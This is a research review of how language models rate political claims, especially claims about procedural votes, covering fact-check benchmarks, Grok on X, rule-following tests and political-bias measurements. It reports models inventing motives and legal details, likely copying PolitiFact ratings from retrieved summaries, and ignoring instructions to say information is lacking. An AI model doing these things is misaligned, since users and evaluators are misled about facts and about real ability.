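where P, the precision, is the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct, and R, the recall, is the share of the claims with that rating that the model identified. In the example, P for "false" is 8/10 and R is 8/8, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The model never answers "true", so its F1 for "true" is 0. The macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.44.

On the 6,137 PolitiFact claims in the table, a program that always answered "False" would have an accuracy of 31% and a macro F1 of only 0.08.

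A model's measured accuracy also depends heavily on how many ratings it can choose from, so an accuracy figure means little without the scale. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false. On PolitiFact's full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on the rating.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

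DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. In the first round, the models were given only the claim and the speaker's name. Some could reason (work through a problem in writing before answering), and some could search the web. In the second round, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles from a database. In both rounds, models could answer that they didn't have enough information.

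| Model and help | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "False" | 31% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o alone | 27% | 0.26 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 42% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 32% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o with nine summaries | 86% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search and six summaries | 92% | 0.92 |

The 15 models also included Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are now most useful for comparing the different kinds of help.

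Reasoning made little difference. It raised macro F1 by an average of 0.06 in the models it helped, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than the ordinary version. This isn't very surprising, because a model can't use reasoning to work out how a senator voted if it never learned the vote.

Web search helped GPT-4o a great deal but did not help Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may rarely have found anything useful.

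The summaries helped most, raising macro F1 by an average of 233%. The database held 24,451 of them, and it nearly always contained one about the very claim that the model was rating. That summary appeared among the first three results 96% of the time. It also ended with PolitiFact's rating, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. (Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, still managed a macro F1 of only 0.44.)

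DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information and can reach the correct rating once they have it. Their experiment can't fully support the second conclusion, because the summaries the models received included the ratings, so the models never had to work from the evidence alone. Removing the ratings would have been a better test.

### Claims that nobody has checked

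A database of past fact-checks is much less useful for a claim about last week's vote, because nobody has fact-checked it yet. GPT-4o's results with web search are a better guide to accuracy on new claims, though still an optimistic one. It linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Even if all of those answers were right, it must have matched PolitiFact on at least 57% of the other claims to reach 77% overall. That is far better than its 27% without search, so search probably helped with more than finding PolitiFact's verdict. But GPT-4o may have used PolitiFact's article without linking to it, or found another organization's fact-check, so 57% isn't an estimate of its accuracy on claims that nobody has checked.

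A database can also mislead a model when the right article is missing. DeVerna and colleagues told the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but the models often gave a rating anyway. If a user asked about a new post on one of Collins's votes, an assistant might retrieve PolitiFact's check of the Platner ad, which concerned a different vote, and apply its rating of False to the new post.

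A model may have relevant evidence and still misjudge a claim because it overlooks that evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends on how the evidence is arranged in the prompt, and cites earlier work in which models used information less effectively when it was in the middle of a long text. An assistant that retrieved all of H.R. 7008 could still miss the voter-ID rule in the bill's third section.

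Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested more directly how a published fact-check changes models' answers. Starting in February 2026, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims just before publishing articles on them, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Several models initially accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but their answers were all correct after the article was published. Two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth as real after publication.

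Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from these counts. Most of the errors also involved pictures or videos, which are probably harder to check than a recorded vote. Some errors were closer to viral claims about votes, such as Grok's false statement that Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI said the test did not represent the ordinary ChatGPT experience. These are fair objections to using the results as a score for current products, but they don't weaken the before-and-after comparison much, since Full Fact reached the models the same way both times.

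Other tests of chatbots on false claims have had mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In August, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines. AI summaries above search results did worse. Both tests used claims that were simply false, whereas a post about a procedural vote usually starts from a real vote.

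The weaknesses that Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found in chatbots are more relevant. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, including some on voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that made the same mistake with legislatures might assume that Wyoming needs only a simple majority to introduce a bill in a budget session.

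### How often fact-checkers agree with one another

The comparisons so far treat one fact-checker's rating as the correct answer, which assumes that other professionals would have chosen the same rating. A study of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and Perplexity, a chatbot that also answers there, tested that assumption.

Users can tag either bot under a post and ask if it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. The paper's September 2026 revision counted 1,555,275, according to *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers to rate a small sample of the posts, and enlarged that sample for the revision.

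| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Grok's score of 57.9% is close to what a professional fact-checker would have achieved. If one of the three fact-checkers had taken the test in Grok's place, the other two would have agreed with that person only about 59.3% of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect Grok to do much better. Most of its apparent failure comes from posts on which professionals themselves disagree.

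The revised result doesn't show that Grok is as good as a fact-checker. With only 188 posts, chance could move either percentage by several points, and the gap was statistically significant in the paper's first version. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through an API did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The revised result is for Grok-3, which newer versions have superseded.

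Similar rates of agreement can also include very different mistakes. A split between "half true" and "mostly false" counts as one disagreement, even though a reader would learn roughly the same thing from either rating. So does a bot answering "true" where a fact-checker answers "false", which misleads the reader far more. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and 13.6% of the ratings were direct opposites. Without the same figure for the fact-checkers, there is no way to tell whether the bots' disagreements were more serious.

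The rate at which these professionals agreed with one another also casts doubt on the best results from PolitiFact's archive. GPT-4o with nine summaries matched PolitiFact 86% of the time, which is a much higher rate. The comparison is rough because the claims were different, but the gap is so large that GPT-4o probably copied the answers.

Newer models also disagree with each other. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study from the fact-checking company Lenz with university co-authors, five leading models rated 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale and failed to agree unanimously on 63% of them. A reader who asks a second assistant about a post could therefore easily get a different rating. The 63% figure doesn't show that models are less consistent than fact-checkers, because agreement among five models is a much harder standard than agreement between two people.

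### What people ask Grok on X

These disagreements matter more if the bot's answer is the only check a reader sees, as seems to be usual on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Users asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8% of them and asked for other information in 36.6%. About 38% of the exchanges touched on politics.

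Bobek and colleagues then checked whether the posts that users had asked Grok about also received Community Notes, which volunteers write to add context to posts on X. A note becomes visible only if contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. Of the 69,157 posts, only 4.9% received any note, visible or not. Among posts that someone had asked Grok to verify, about 10% received a note and 2.2% received one that other contributors rated helpful.

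Political posts had about 29% lower odds of getting a helpful note than otherwise similar posts. This may be because a political note has to satisfy people who usually disagree. For a post like the one about Baldwin, they would have to agree that a literally correct statement is misleading.

Grok is also much faster. In 86% of cases where a post eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok first. The median helpful note arrived 21 hours after the post, while Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request. But the median reply had only 44 views, so Grok's answers mostly inform the person who asked. Bobek and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were correct.

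In Wack and Warren's more recent sample, from January and February 2026, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave no source. A reader checking a claim about a vote would need the roll call and the name of the motion, which a phrase like "reports confirm this" doesn't provide.

Readers seem to take such answers seriously. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the US, Renault and colleagues found that seeing a language model's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Wrong answers could presumably persuade readers too.

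### Claims that are true but misleading

Claims about votes often fall in the middle of the scale between true and false, where verdicts are least stable. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies by verdict. When both people read a reply as a clear "true" or "false", they chose the same one 99% of the time. With "mixed" and "declined" included, their agreement fell to 84%, and most of the disagreements were over "mixed".

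Perplexity also judged a sample of the same posts. Among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. But it rated 100 of the 167 posts that Grok had called mixed as accurate. This may be partly because Perplexity had to say whether each post's central claim was accurate, and a post can mislead even when its central claim is accurate.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Some automated systems are poorly suited to detecting such content because they split a claim into small statements and verify each one. Applied to the post about Baldwin, that method would confirm that she voted no, that the vote concerned H.R. 7008, and that H.R. 7008 would restrict stock trading by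 members of Congress. The system could then rate the post true, even though a reader is likely to be misled into inferring that Baldwin opposes such restrictions, a claim the post doesn't contain.

A model can also be too skeptical of claims about procedural votes. "Fifty-one Republicans voted to block an amendment that would have released the Epstein files" is accurate, but a model that had learned to distrust every such claim might rate it half true. This over-correction makes ratings too low, while overreading generally makes them too high. Both lower a model's overall accuracy score, so the score doesn't show which error the model tends to make.

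Vote claims may also be harder to judge because they sound like plain facts. In a 2025 comparison of five models on 61,514 claims in several languages, the models misclassified factual-sounding claims more often than opinions, probably because a model can often recognize an opinion from its wording but needs outside knowledge to check a fact. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. This tendency may also help explain its very low score in the University of Texas test. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and the others named in the comparison, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA 3.1 and Mixtral 8x7B.

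None of these studies reports separate results for claims about votes. Wack and Warren come closest, with a category for politics and government. Grok judged 52% of the posts in that category accurate, almost the same as in the whole sample. That figure describes the posts that people doubted and doesn't measure how often Grok was right. DeVerna and colleagues collected PolitiFact's topic tags but broke down their scores only by rating and by year.

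Even a breakdown of the archive study's data might be inconclusive. Devasier and colleagues found only 79 suitable vote claims in 21,024 PolitiFact articles. At that rate, the 6,137 claims in the archive study would include about 23, and only some of those would concern procedural votes.

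## How well models apply procedural rules and explain why members voted as they did

An assistant can often work out what a vote did from the rules and the record alone. For example, it can conclude from the 53 votes for cloture on H.R. 7008 that the bill didn't reach the floor, even if nobody has written about the vote. But it can't work out from the Senate's rules why Tammy Baldwin voted no. It needs evidence of what she said.

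A model could apply rules well and still invent motives for members' votes, so it makes sense to look at the tests of each ability separately. None of these tests uses actual legislative votes.

### Rules that no model has seen before

In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow rules they could not have learned in training. Their benchmark, RuleWorld, contains 4.94 million invented rules, such as "If A is in desert, A will be slightly disappointed." The rules were made absurd so that common sense won't help. A model receives a question with a long list of rules and must find and apply the relevant ones.

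Some questions need only one rule. "Parallel" questions join up to four separate questions, which together need up to eight rules. "Multi-hop" questions are chains of up to four steps, in which each conclusion triggers the next rule. In one of these, a duck starts with ten livers. A cat believes the duck, which sends the duck to a royal court, and this makes it severely depressed. The depression gives it two eternal souls, and each soul brings three muddy livers, so the answer is 16.

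Legislative procedure requires similar chains of reasoning, as with the vote to table the amendment that would have removed section 2019 from H.R. 6500. A model that misses one step gets the answer backwards.

The table shows accuracy for rules written in plain English. The figures for 100 rules are averages of the published scores for questions of different lengths.

| Model | Parallel, 100 rules | Parallel, 1,000 rules | Chains, 100 rules | Chains, 1,000 rules |
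|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 72% | 78% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 76% | 53% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 91% | 73% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 86% | 87% | 64% |

GPT-5.5 handled parallel questions equally well with either list, but every model did much worse on chained questions with the longer list. Part of the gap between the two tasks comes from the scoring, because a parallel answer earns credit for each correct part, while a chain has only one final answer to score. The samples were small, with about 50 questions for each chain length, which may be why GPT-5.5 scored higher on three-step chains (90%) than on two-step chains (70%) when the list had 100 rules. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

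The long list of rules accounted for only some of the errors. When Yu and colleagues gave three models only the rules they needed, accuracy still ranged from 74% to 90%. An assistant may therefore find the right rule and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Yu and colleagues also trained a small model to search for rules again before each step. With 1,000 rules, it averaged 89% across all the tasks, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it had the advantage of training on the same rules. Without that training, a small model using two standard methods of repeated searching scored 18% and 20% with 10,000 rules, about the same as when it searched once.

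The errors Yu and colleagues describe include a model stopping before the end of a chain of reasoning. Another model did not apply a rule about a duck that "gains" souls to a duck that "gets" them, because it treated the two words as different. Yu and colleagues fairly count this as a mistake, since the words mean the same thing in their made-up world. In a legislature, the same caution would often be right, because terms with similar everyday meanings can name different motions. For example, postponing a bill is not the same as tabling it.

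### How far these rules resemble a legislature's

Nobody could guess parliamentary rules, or RuleWorld's, from common sense. The biggest difference is that RuleWorld's rules never conflict, while rules of procedure have many exceptions and sometimes change, as the rule on motions to recommit did in 2021. But models' training data includes a great deal about Congress, and a question about one motion usually requires a handful of rules, not a search through a thousand. RuleWorld's scores could therefore understate how well models handle a familiar motion in Congress and overstate how well they handle an unusual exception in a state legislature.

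*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to real rules. It covers nested exceptions, in which one "unless" sits inside another, and draws partly on the British Nationality Act 1981. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right in one section of the test. That is a good score, but the model still missed about one in ten, even though the rules have definite answers.

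One failure pattern in that test, "exemption anchoring", could easily affect answers about procedure. After finding that the main route has failed, a model does not check the other routes separately. In Maine, it might answer that no ban on AI-generated abuse images could reach the 2026 session because the Legislative Council rejected LR 2652. That answer would miss the right to appeal and the exemption for carried-over bills such as LD 524.

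A possible remedy is to have a model translate the rules into code once and let ordinary software apply them. In *Confidently Wrong*, this approach gave the same results as the benchmark's formal version of the rules in all 225 scenarios. Someone would still have to check that the translation was accurate. Legislatures also often set their rules aside by unanimous consent, so the software would also need a record of that day's proceedings.

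Models also have trouble with statutes more generally. *DeonticBench* (2026) collects 6,232 tasks about what statutes and policies require, permit or forbid, and every model tested struggled on the hardest ones.

### Questions about what is in a bill

The rules show what a motion did to a bill, but a reader also needs to know what the bill contained. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about legislation and other policy documents. The system searches for passages, decides whether they are enough, and can search again, up to four rounds in total. A separate check compares each statement in the draft answer with the passages it cites and removes unsupported statements.

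The benchmark has 360 questions about a frozen collection of 3,501 document versions, mostly US federal and state bills. The questions are split evenly among four types, which are factual, temporal, comparative and multi-hop. Within each type, a third of the questions concern one bill, a third concern two and a third concern four. For 120 questions, the system has to find out which bills are relevant. A language model wrote the questions, so they may be tidier than those people ask after seeing a post.

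The results below cover each system's top 15 passages. Precision is the share of those passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant passages that were among those 15.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 51.4% | 72.9% |
| Search by meaning | 58.9% | 78.5% |
| Both searches combined | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| AI-Voyager with one round of search | 56.2% | 73.7% |
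| AI-Voyager without the check on statements | 58.3% | 76.5% |
| AI-Voyager | 67.5% | 83.0% |

The full system beat the best simple search by only 2.5 points of recall, while making more than four times as many model calls. Its recall was highest on temporal questions, at 89.9%, and lowest on comparative ones, at 78.1%. Questions averaged about 15 relevant passages, so some had more than 15, and no system could have scored 100% on those. Still, a missed passage could matter a lot, for example if it were the voter-ID section of H.R. 7008.

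These scores measure how well the system finds evidence, and Gaikwad and colleagues say that the accuracy of its answers needs a separate assessment. They had two auditors grade the system's answers to 100 questions for correctness, groundedness and citation support, on a scale from 0 to 4. A content filter blocked three of the questions. On the other 97, the auditors gave the same grade 92 times for each measure. This 95% is the rate at which the auditors agreed, not the system's accuracy, since they could have agreed on low grades. The paper does not report the grades.

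The benchmark also doesn't cover votes. Its collection consists of bills, laws and city policies. When a bill has several versions, the benchmark uses the final text if there is one, which may differ from the text that members voted on earlier.

In a separate study, 24 people aged 18 to 24 used the system to explore two bills about AI. Citations made several of them trust the answers more, but few checked the sources. One participant described citations as a way to cross-check, then said, "I have not checked the sources here." If an answer gives an invented motive for a vote next to a real link to the roll call, many readers will probably believe the motive too.

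### Guessing the reasons for a proposal

The closest test of whether models can explain political reasons comes from Romania, where proposed laws include an official statement of reasons. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models descriptions of 15 proposals and asked them to write the most likely statement for each. Each model answered five times per proposal, for a total of 450 answers. Another language model compared the answers with the official statements and scored them from 1 to 5.

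| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Facts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The top three models all scored above 4.6 for closeness, but Lucau and Voicu also found that every model invented plausible reasons for politically unusual proposals. Scores can still be high because the reasons for many laws are predictable. If a proposal carries out an EU directive, the official statement will say that Romania has to do so, and a model can guess that without knowing anything about Romanian politics. Proposals like these, along with procedural amendments, averaged 4.53 across the six models, while a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution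 averaged 3.93.

A score of 3.93 is less impressive for a guess than it looks, because the grader never gave less than 3 and 3.93 is near the middle of the range it used. The grader also tended to give longer answers higher scores, and the top three models wrote the longest answers. In addition, the closeness score rewards resemblance to the official statement. A model could guess that money for a religious institution would protect the nation's heritage and serve the community, and those phrases might resemble the statement even if the sponsor's real argument was about a leaking roof.

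Some answers contained invented details even when their general argument was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between the quality of its arguments and the accuracy of its facts. Its errors included made-up article numbers, wrong dates and references to institutions that did not fit. A reader without legal training would be unlikely to spot these errors.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model had reproduced the sponsors' public case for a proposal. It wouldn't show that this was their real motive, or why anyone else voted for or against the proposal. The models also had to guess what the official statement said, whereas an assistant with web search could read it. The study is therefore most useful as evidence of what a model does without a statement, which is the usual situation with a procedural vote.

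Models can also predict votes without identifying the reasons for them. Lucau and Voicu cite work by Kreutner and colleagues in which a model simulated European Parliament votes with an F1 score of 0.793, weighted by how common each kind of vote was. A model might do fairly well at this by learning how each political group tends to vote. It could then easily describe the group's usual position as if it were the member's own reason.

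### An invented motive

Suppose a reader notices that most of the 13 Democrats who voted to pass H.R. 7008 had just voted to send it back to committee, and asks an assistant why. A model could easily write something like this:

> They wanted the committee to strengthen the ban on stock trading. When that failed, they accepted the weaker bill as a first step.

This fits both votes and may even be true of some of the 13. But they may instead have hoped that the committee would remove the voter-ID rule, or have followed their party on a motion they expected to lose. The roll calls fit all of these explanations, and the answer presents one of them as fact. A better answer would be:

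The motion to send the bill back to committee failed 211–218, and no Democrat voted against the motion. Seth Magaziner, the Democrat who offered it, put the text of a stricter ban in the record and said House rules prevented him from including that text in the motion. Even if the motion had passed, the committee would not have had to adopt his text. A search found no statement from the 13 Democrats explaining their two votes.

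The word "said" shows that the explanation is Magaziner's. The next sentence gives readers a fact they need to judge that explanation, without accusing him of hiding his real reasons. The assistant could honestly write the last sentence only if it had searched, preferably in the floor debate and the members' press releases as well as the news.

An assistant can make some inferences about motives. Since no Democrat opposed the motion, party loyalty very likely played some part, and an answer that left this out could seem naive. But the assistant needs to say that it is inferring this from the vote count, and that the inference can't explain any one member's choice.

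The assistant should also avoid applying one member's reasons to everyone who voted the same way. Chrissy Houlahan's speech is good evidence of the reasons she gave for voting against H.R. 7008, but 197 other members also voted no.

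## Where neutrality and accuracy conflict

An assistant can describe a motion correctly, avoid guessing at motives, and still be unfair. It might answer an accusation against a Democrat by explaining at length why the no vote was only procedural, then leave the same accusation against a Republican unchallenged. AI companies test their models for this bias, but a model can pass such tests by being equally vague, or equally wrong, about both parties.

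Researchers use "neutrality" in at least three senses:

- Even-handedness means treating equivalent requests from opposing sides in the same way. Researchers measure it by sending a model mirrored requests and comparing the answers.
- Balanced approval means that people on both sides of an issue like an answer about equally. Researchers measure it with surveys.
- Unslanted wording means that an answer doesn't favor a side through its tone, emphasis or selection of facts. Human or AI graders read answers and look for signs of slant.

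None of the three senses of neutrality requires an answer to be true, and an answer can be neutral in one sense but not in another. For example, an assistant that refused to discuss any politician's votes would be even-handed, but few people on either side would approve.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test made of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges three things:

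- whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported
- whether they acknowledge opposing views
- whether the model refused either request

On the first measure, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have replaced most of these.

Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but none of the test's three scores measures it. The grader compares the strength of the evidence in the two answers but doesn't check whether that evidence is real.

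Graders also disagree about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as an additional grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one only acknowledged that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs down, which seems right. "Legislative procedure is complicated and people interpret this vote differently" would not help someone who wants to know what a vote decided.

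Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, used the same pairs to compare versions of a small Llama model. The original version, told to be unbiased, was the most even-handed at 82% but also refused most often, in 8.7% of its answers. A version trained on slanted articles labeled with their slant scored 65% and refused 0.5% of the time. A high even-handedness score therefore needs to be read alongside the refusal rate.

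OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach and looks for bias in single answers. It defines five kinds:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing political questions without a valid reason

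The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models.

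OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics.

None of OpenAI's five measures covers factual accuracy either. But the first excludes factual disagreement, and the fourth applies only where there are several legitimate viewpoints, so a model shouldn't lose points for plainly correcting a user about what a motion was. The bigger limitation is that OpenAI left out behavior tied to web search, which an assistant usually needs to find a recent vote.

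### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, argue that a neutral answer to a controversial question is one that both sides approve of as much as possible, and about equally. They begin with the answers that no alternative beats, meaning that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From this set, P, they choose the answer y* with the smallest gap in approval:

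y* = the answer y in P that minimizes |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores, from 0 to 1. Without the first condition, an answer that everyone hated equally would count as neutral.

To test this, they took 200 questions on 20 divisive US issues from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered each one normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

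| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |

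On average, liberals and conservatives each rated a balanced answer about 0.06 lower in approval than one that took their side, a drop of under 10%. That is a small loss for an answer that the other side also accepts. But the drop was larger on some topics, including 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on defunding the police. Approval was also significantly lower for politically charged questions, which people who paste in a viral post often ask.

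Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore support giving both sides' arguments when people disagree about values, but don't show that a balanced answer is best when the record settles the matter. For example, an assistant could probably please more people by calling a vote "procedural to some and a vote on the merits to others" than by naming the motion, even when the record shows which motion it was.

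They expect approval to favor accuracy in the long run, since people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave this for future research. Their expectation depends on readers noticing the errors, and few readers know enough about a motion to recommit to notice them.

### Training a model to be consistent

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train political bias out of a model. They first built a test from 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asked models to describe each as good, bad, right or wrong. They scored the responses on sentiment consistency, which measures whether the model used similar rhetoric for both subjects, and helpfulness consistency, which measures how fully it did what the user asked.

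They use two scores because a model can easily do well on only one of them. A model that hedges about everything will sound balanced but won't help much, while one that argues whatever it is told to will be helpful but may slant each answer.

In training, an AI judge compared some of the model's answers with a left-slanted and a right-slanted answer on the same topic. The reward for each of the model's answers compared this way was its balance score multiplied by its helpfulness score. A substantive answer midway between the two slanted ones earned 4 × 3 = 12 points, a strongly slanted answer earned 1 × 3 = 3, a balanced but evasive answer earned 4 × 1 = 4, and an empty answer earned nothing.

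| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The small trained model beat every larger model on both scores, and its score on Anthropic's test of even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone may not be enough, because telling Claude to be even-handed made its rhetoric more consistent but its answers less helpful by almost the same amount.

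The effect on accuracy is unknown because Phan and colleagues report no test of it. Their judge rewards specific evidence, such as dates and statistics, but its instructions don't include checking whether the evidence is correct. A model could therefore earn points for an invented roll-call number. The midpoint between two slanted answers may also be false. Phan and colleagues argue that the training affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone, which is plausible but needs testing.

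Helpfulness consistency could also do harm here. If a user asks for an argument that a procedural vote proves a senator opposes veterans, a model can score well by making that argument equally forcefully about senators from both parties, even though both answers would infer too much from the vote.

### Questions that force a choice

Some evidence of political bias comes from quizzes that ask a model to agree or disagree with statements such as "The government should regulate corporations more." *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that these quizzes can create an apparent slant. A model can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides, so it has to pick one, and its default choices may happen to match answers scored as liberal.

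Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version often took a side. The later one gave balanced summaries on political topics, although its internal representation of partisanship remained.

This shows that a model can be balanced when the format allows it. But Tam examined one small model and did not give it a forced-choice quiz for comparison, so the result doesn't establish that the format explains the slant in earlier studies. Slant also appears in open-ended answers. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, the normal answers of four of the five models pleased liberals more. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' discussions of contentious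 topics.

The argument is still useful for claims about votes. "Did Maine Democrats vote against banning these images, yes or no?" is a forced choice. Answering "yes" would read too much into the vote, and answering "no" could over-correct. If researchers counted one-word answers, they might find a partisan slant in a model that would have explained the vote fairly in three sentences. But a forced choice is fine when the record settles the question, as with "Was this a vote on final passage?"

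### The Maine vote with the parties swapped

The October 2025 vote in Maine, when five Democratic leaders kept a proposed ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse images out of the next session, contains both kinds of question. The council was voting on whether to admit a request. Anyone can check this, so an assistant should state it plainly. The following answer would be false balance:

> Democrats describe this as a procedural vote, while Republicans describe it as a vote against a ban.

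An answer that only reports what each party says about a motion might do so fairly, but it leaves the reader thinking that the nature of the motion is a matter of opinion.

People can reasonably disagree about whether the vote amounted to opposing the ban. On one reading, the five could have let a ban go forward and refused, which is opposition in practice. On the other, a member could reject this request and still want a ban, since a similar bill was already waiting. An assistant should give both readings and add that the council recorded no reasons. It doesn't have to include the claim that the five wanted the images to stay legal as a third reading, because nothing in the record supports it.

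A model's answer should change very little if the party labels are reversed and the vote is otherwise the same. In the reversed case, five Republican leaders voted no, a sixth voted yes, the sponsor was a Republican, and a liberal site ran the headline "Maine Republicans Vote Down Proposed Bill to Ban AI Child Porn".

| Part of the answer | With the parties swapped |
|---|---|
| What the motion was | Identical |
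| What the no votes did | The same verb, so if Democrats "blocked" the request, Republicans "blocked" it too |
| The similar bill already waiting | As prominent as before |
| The sponsor and the sixth leader's yes vote | The same facts with new labels |
| Why members voted no | Still unknown |
| Whether the vote amounted to opposing a ban | Both readings, in the same order and at the same length |

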